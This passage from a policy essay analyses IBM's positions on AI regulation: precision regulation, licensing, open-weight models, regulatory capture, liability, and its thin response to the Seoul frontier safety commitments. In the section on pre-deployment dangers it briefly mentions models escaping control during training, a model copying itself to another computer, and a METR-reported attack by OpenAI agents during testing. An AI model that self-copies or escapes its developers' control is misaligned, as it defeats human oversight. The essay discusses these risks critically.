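Whether attention to extreme risks takes legislators' time away from present harms therefore needs to be tested separately. The 2023 hearing is one small piece of evidence. It lasted almost three hours, while the pause letter was still news, and the senators asked mainly about elections, copyright, local newspapers, children, privacy and jobs. Near the end Marcus observed that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and thought that appropriate. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* likewise found policymakers inclined to dismiss fears of extinction. Talk of extinction can't have taken up much of the hearing, but a single hearing doesn't show what happened in Congress over the following years. A proper test would be to check whether bills on present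 harms stalled when lawmakers took up proposals about extreme risks, or whether the two advanced together.

Whether research on extinction takes money from research on present harms depends on who is paying. A donor who cares only about human survival might never have paid for a study of biased lending, so that donor's grants for extinction research take nothing from it. A university department or government institute with a fixed budget has to choose between the two. Spending totals alone would not show whether present harms lost funding, since spending on them could rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without the competition. The survey experiments cannot measure any of these effects, so Cox's version of the argument, which concerns public debate and regulation, remains largely untested.

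### Dangers that arise before anyone uses the model

Even if extinction talk does no damage to other causes, Montgomery's policy might still be the right one for both kinds of risk, depending on when the danger begins. She told the senators that regulation should apply at "the point at which technology meets society". A biased hiring program harms nobody until an employer uses it, so her rule would apply in time. But a developer might lose control of a model during training or testing, or a thief might steal it, before it has any customers.

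A general-purpose model also has no single use for a regulator to classify. Senator Mazie Hirono told Montgomery that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, and said regulators would probably have to do "a heck of a lot more" than look at uses. Hirono's time ran out before Montgomery could reply. Precision regulation can address the election case, because the law can punish the fraud without restricting the joke. It is harder to apply to a use that nobody chose, such as a model copying itself to another computer.

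Parts of Montgomery's proposal apply at an earlier stage than the wrench comparison suggests. She wanted developers to disclose how they built a model and how it performed, whatever its eventual use. She also said that companies developing AI should have strong internal governance, or that the law should require it. She wrote that IBM's ethics board had been central to the company's decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. A board like that could halt a dangerous project before release, but it answers to the company.

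Lawmakers could try to stretch the policy by treating the training or testing of a very capable model as a high-risk use in itself. The rules would then cover the attack by OpenAI agents that METR reported, since it happened during testing. But a regulator would have to decide which models were capable enough to count, and would then be regulating the technology, which Montgomery wanted to avoid.

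Drawing that line is hard, which is the best argument for her approach. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what a licensing law should cover, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, but that the threshold would have to move as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, such as persuading people or helping to create new biological agents. Either threshold would miss a simple program that unfairly refuses people loans, which Montgomery's rules would cover. Lawmakers could adopt both kinds of rule, just as, in Graham's example, standards govern how manufacturers build a ladder while other laws deal with a burglar who climbs it.

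## Licensing, open models and the charge of regulatory capture

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain AI models. IBM has opposed this since 2023. Its main argument is that licences would lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it was meant to restrain, often by keeping out their rivals.

### How the charge developed

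Krishna at first objected to "pausing or licensing AI altogether" because he did not expect it to be effective. He told the Indian news agency IANS, in an interview that Lokmat Times carried on August 28, 2023 as *Regulate bad AI use cases, not whole tech*, that he expected bad actors to move from one country to another. He preferred to threaten people who used AI harmfully with fines and criminal charges. The word "altogether" leaves it unclear whether he would have accepted licences for a few models.

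A company training a very large model cannot move abroad as easily as a fraudster with a laptop, because it needs data centres that, by Krishna's own later estimate, cost about $80 billion per gigawatt to fill. His objection is stronger when a good model is already available from another country, because an American licence would not stop people from downloading it. According to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*, he estimated in November 2026 that China was about six months ahead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download.

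*How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023), which Krishna signed and Inquirer Business published on October 10, argues that a licensing regime "risks creating a form of regulatory capture" that would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and "cement the market power of a few players". In another version, addressed to the US Congress and administration, Krishna also asked for public money for the National AI Research Resource to support open development. In April 2025 the Daily Tribune (2025) was still reporting the same advice from IBM, to support open innovation and "not an AI licensing regime".

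Krishna's article offers semiconductors as a precedent. He wrote that governments never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulated when, where and how people used them. But a chip is a physical object, so a government can control where it goes. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and a government that waits to regulate their use may no longer know who has them.

On December 5, 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Its first members included Dell, Sony, AMD, Intel and several universities and start-ups. Darío Gil told the Associated Press that open AI was "not like a thing that is locked in a barrel". *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) described the launch as putting the two companies at odds with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which belonged with Anthropic to a rival industry group,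 the Frontier Model Forum.

O'Brien also quoted Chris Padilla, who called raising fears about open-source innovation "a classic regulatory capture approach". He said IBM's competitor Microsoft had used this approach for decades and had always opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office. IBM had backed one such program, the Linux operating system, since the 1990s.

Krishna raised regulatory capture again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, when a moderator asked him about the concentration of AI in a few hands. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the panel, *State of Play* (2025), he said that heavy-handed regulation leads to capture and, without naming any company, that "one should wonder" whether some of those asking for it would benefit.

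None of these statements mentions extinction. Krishna was talking about licences and heavy regulation, and Padilla about fears of open-source software. Padilla's "fears" could in principle include fears of catastrophe, but his examples were Windows and Office. People confuse Krishna's and Padilla's accusations with one made by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. O'Brien quotes him as worrying that fearmongering about AI "doomsday scenarios" was giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open-source research. LeCun was IBM's ally in the AI Alliance but did not speak for IBM. At IBM, David Cox came closest to LeCun's charge with his remarks about science fiction.

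### How a licence could protect large companies

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. A developer has to hire lawyers, run the required tests and wait for an answer however many customers it has. A $10 million application would add 1 per cent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but would double the cost of one that took $10 million. The large company can also spread the expense over far more sales. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the US anti-regulation campaign group Americans for Prosperity, applies this reasoning to Sam Altman, who could easily recommend licences because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it.

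Open-weight developers would also struggle to meet the continuing duties that usually come with a licence, such as watching for misuse, reporting accidents and withdrawing a dangerous product. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do all of this and can cut off a customer, but once it publishes the weights it can do almost none of it, because strangers hold copies that it cannot see, change or recall. A licence with such duties would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

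That is a serious drawback for open development, but it is also why some people want the restriction. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which O'Brien quotes, acknowledged large benefits from widely available weights but warned that users could remove a model's safeguards. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a future AI that had learned how to start its own biological laboratory. A company that sold access to such a system could at least try to refuse dangerous requests, but a company that had published the weights could not take them back if it had misjudged the system's abilities.

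IBM replies that openness makes AI safer. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) says open models attract more scrutiny, so someone is more likely to find and patch their vulnerabilities. This is true of ordinary software, where users want the patch, and it also helps a bank that wants a reliable model. Patching does much less about a terrorist who has downloaded an old version and does not want to update it.

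Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, told the Davos panel that two years of open models had shown them to be harmless. The evidence is encouraging about the models of that time, although nobody can fully check it, because people can use a downloaded model without leaving a record. It is also weak evidence about models with abilities that those early ones lacked.

At Davos, Krishna estimated the cost of heavy regulation. If the world had a billion AI applications and each needed an outside audit costing $100,000, he said, the bill would be $100 trillion. That is a good argument against auditing every application, but it doesn't apply to Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most capable models, of which there are few. Krishna also said that it cost about a billion dollars to get a vaccine through the US Food and Drug Administration. Even at that price, approving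 20 models would cost $20 billion, or 0.25% of the $8 trillion he expected the industry to spend on data centres. But almost no start-up could afford a billion dollars for approval, so his worry about regulatory capture still holds.

### Motives and thresholds

A company may be right about a danger and also profit from the rules against it. We would have to test an AI model to find out whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and the developer's share price is irrelevant to the result. A company's financial motive does matter when outsiders have to take its word for something, such as the results of private tests, because it gives them a reason to ask for independent evidence.

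The charge of regulatory capture is even weaker against the 2023 extinction statement. Many of its signatories were academics with no large model to protect, and the statement did not ask for licences. The worry also predates OpenAI, one of the companies that might profit from it. Francesca Rossi signed an open letter in January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI was founded, and a document attached to the letter discussed the "control problem". Even if companies later exploited a sincere concern, that would be a reason to examine the laws they propose and would not change the probability of extinction.

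A legislature can also protect small developers with a threshold, so that the law covers only models above a certain level of cost, computing power or ability. Thresholds weaken the capture argument a great deal, but they can become outdated as AI gets cheaper. At Davos, Krishna said he could already see how to make AI 30 times cheaper. If he is right, a model that costs $300 million to train today would eventually cost $10 million. A threshold based on ability would still cover that model, but one based on cost might not. By then the developer might be a small company or a university, and legislators would have to choose between leaving a dangerous model unregulated and imposing on small developers the burden that IBM warns about. They might reasonably impose that burden if the model could help to cause a pandemic, and exempt small developers in nearly every other case.

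Krishna's position is compatible with that choice. He told the Davos panel that about 90 per cent of AI's uses carried little risk, and that governments should keep heavy regulation for extreme cases, where there was "a nation-level risk" or a matter of life and death. Human extinction would obviously be one of those cases, but he has not accepted that a model could pose such a risk before anyone uses it.

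IBM has its own commercial interest in cheap, open models. Its models compete poorly on size, and it earns money by helping other businesses choose, run and govern AI, which is easier when good models are cheap and anyone can modify them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train, Krishna presented it to investors as support for IBM's strategy (Goldman, 2025, *IBM's CEO touted DeepSeek AI as a validation of his strategy*). A few days later, an article appeared under his name with a headline claiming that DeepSeek "proved us right".

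In November 2026 Krishna also told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that within three to five years open-weight models could process 80 per cent of all tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and leave 20 per cent to large proprietary models. EconoTimes noted that this forecast covers tokens, not revenue. *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %* reports Krishna's estimate that open-weight models cost 10 to 25 per cent as much per token as proprietary ones. At a tenth of the price, an 80 per cent share of tokens would bring in about 29 per cent of the spending.

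Krishna's interest in that outcome does not make his forecast wrong, just as Altman's interest does not refute a warning. But if the forecast comes true, most AI use will be on systems that the original developer cannot supervise. That would make safeguards inside the model less dependable and testing before release more important.

### Liability in place of licences

In an autumn 2023 interview with Politico, published as *IBM CEO*, Krishna said that developers should be legally liable for flaws that cause harm, and that companies using AI should be liable for misusing it. He said "two thousand years of economic history" had shown that liability makes people more accountable. In his signed article, he called Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, a "cautionary tale". IBM has not asked for immunity, and its request for liability was unusual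 for a technology company. This counts against the view that IBM simply wants to be left alone.

Krishna has been less clear about how much responsibility developers should bear. At Davos he asked governments to "hold model developers accountable for what they are producing", but later in the same session he agreed with Mensch that responsibility should fall on whoever deploys an application, "not the developer of the model". The two statements are compatible if developers are responsible for defects and for the guardrails they promised, and deployers for how they use the model, though Krishna did not say this explicitly.

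Liability also affects competition. Developers of open-weight models could face claims over what strangers did with their models, and small developers could not afford many lawsuits. Krishna acknowledged to Politico that IBM would face legal risk under his rules, but said the risk was limited because IBM mainly built models for other companies. He contrasted this with ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could use. His preferred rule would therefore cost IBM less than it would cost OpenAI or Meta, and he suspects supporters of licences of seeking roughly the same kind of advantage for themselves.

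Liability may well work better than licensing for ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring program, because it gives a company a reason to find problems that no regulator thought to check. It works badly for the largest harms, because a company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company no more reason to avoid a $5 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one.

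### A softer line on government review

Krishna had long wanted federal legislation, and told Axios in October 2025 that he was sorry Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. He also thought existing laws could deal with much misuse. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* made a similar argument, asking the working group to explain why California needed additional AI regulations when existing laws might cover many of the new problems.

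In 2026 Krishna accepted something closer to a check before release. In May, Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* reported his response to the US government's examination of large companies' models for national security risks. He said the examination would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgement "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would not.

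President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that roughly matched this description. It encourages developers to give the government early access to advanced models, so that officials and companies can find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers find them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks had secured a 30-day limit on testing before release and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models.

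Krishna backed the order the next day. CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation* quotes him as wanting "light guardrails" that would let the government step in when it had some evidence that something might be too dangerous. In CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, he calls the order "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", because federal agencies could refuse to buy anything from a company that did not take part.

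The order does not create a licensing regime, since a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it, but the practical difference is smaller for a large federal supplier. Much of the capture argument does not apply to the order, because it leaves small developers alone and sets a time limit. Krishna's support suggests that he objects more to slow, general permission requirements than to government review itself. However, his condition that officials have evidence of danger would be hard to meet for loss of control, since a model that behaves well in tests may show no sign of danger until it is in use.

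He remained wary of regulation. In November he told IANS that Europe had regulated so hard that there was "no ecosystem at all", according to Prokerala's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026). This fits poorly with two earlier IBM statements. In the Senate, Christina Montgomery had approvingly cited the European Union's planned AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, the main idea of precision regulation. At Davos, Krishna had cited Mistral, a European company, as proof that a newcomer could build good models for much less than people assumed.

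### IBM's safety commitments

IBM has been more willing to sign voluntary commitments than to accept binding rules on models. In 2023 it joined other companies in pledging to the White House to build safe models. Armitage listed it among roughly 100 companies, academics and other bodies expected at the Bletchley Park summit that November. On the summit's first day, techUK (2023) published an article in which IBM called agreement on guardrails against "the current and longer-term risks of AI" necessary and possible. IBM's first request in the article, though, was for lawmakers to focus on high-risk uses.

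The most specific promise came in May 2024, when IBM and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

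IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* on February 7, 2025, a few days before the summit. It describes the company's ethics principles, its data management and a four-step guide to building its Granite models, and says these align with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. It sets no threshold for severe risk and does not say when IBM would stop developing a model. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore puts IBM in its own category, as a company that summarised its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks".

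IBM has a partial defence, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. IBM does not build such models, so it has little to set thresholds for. But it signed the commitments anyway, and did not give this explanation in its document. It could have written a short framework that would take effect if its models ever became capable enough. METR has drafted an example for developers who have not reached the frontier.

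The table compares IBM with its partner Meta and with two developers of large proprietary models. Several of the statements date from 2023, and the companies' positions may have changed since.

| Company | Stated view of the danger | Licensing and open models | Framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Krishna worries about misuse and thinks a takeover far-fetched (2023 onwards) | Opposes a licensing regime and supports open models; accepts quick federal reviews (2026) | None; summary of existing practices (2025) |
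| Meta | LeCun, then chief AI scientist, criticised talk of "doomsday scenarios" (2023) | Co-founded the AI Alliance to promote open models (2023) | *Frontier AI Framework* |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement (2023) | Altman asked for licences for the most capable models (2023) | *Preparedness Framework* |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement (2023) | Sells proprietary models (2026) | *Responsible Scaling Policy* |

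Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company has good safety practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, and most scored poorly. Still, outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, and the company can improve it. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Meta's example is awkward for IBM because both companies had promised a framework and Meta published one, even though it shared IBM's enthusiasm for open models and one of its most senior scientists was more scornful of extinction talk than anyone at IBM.
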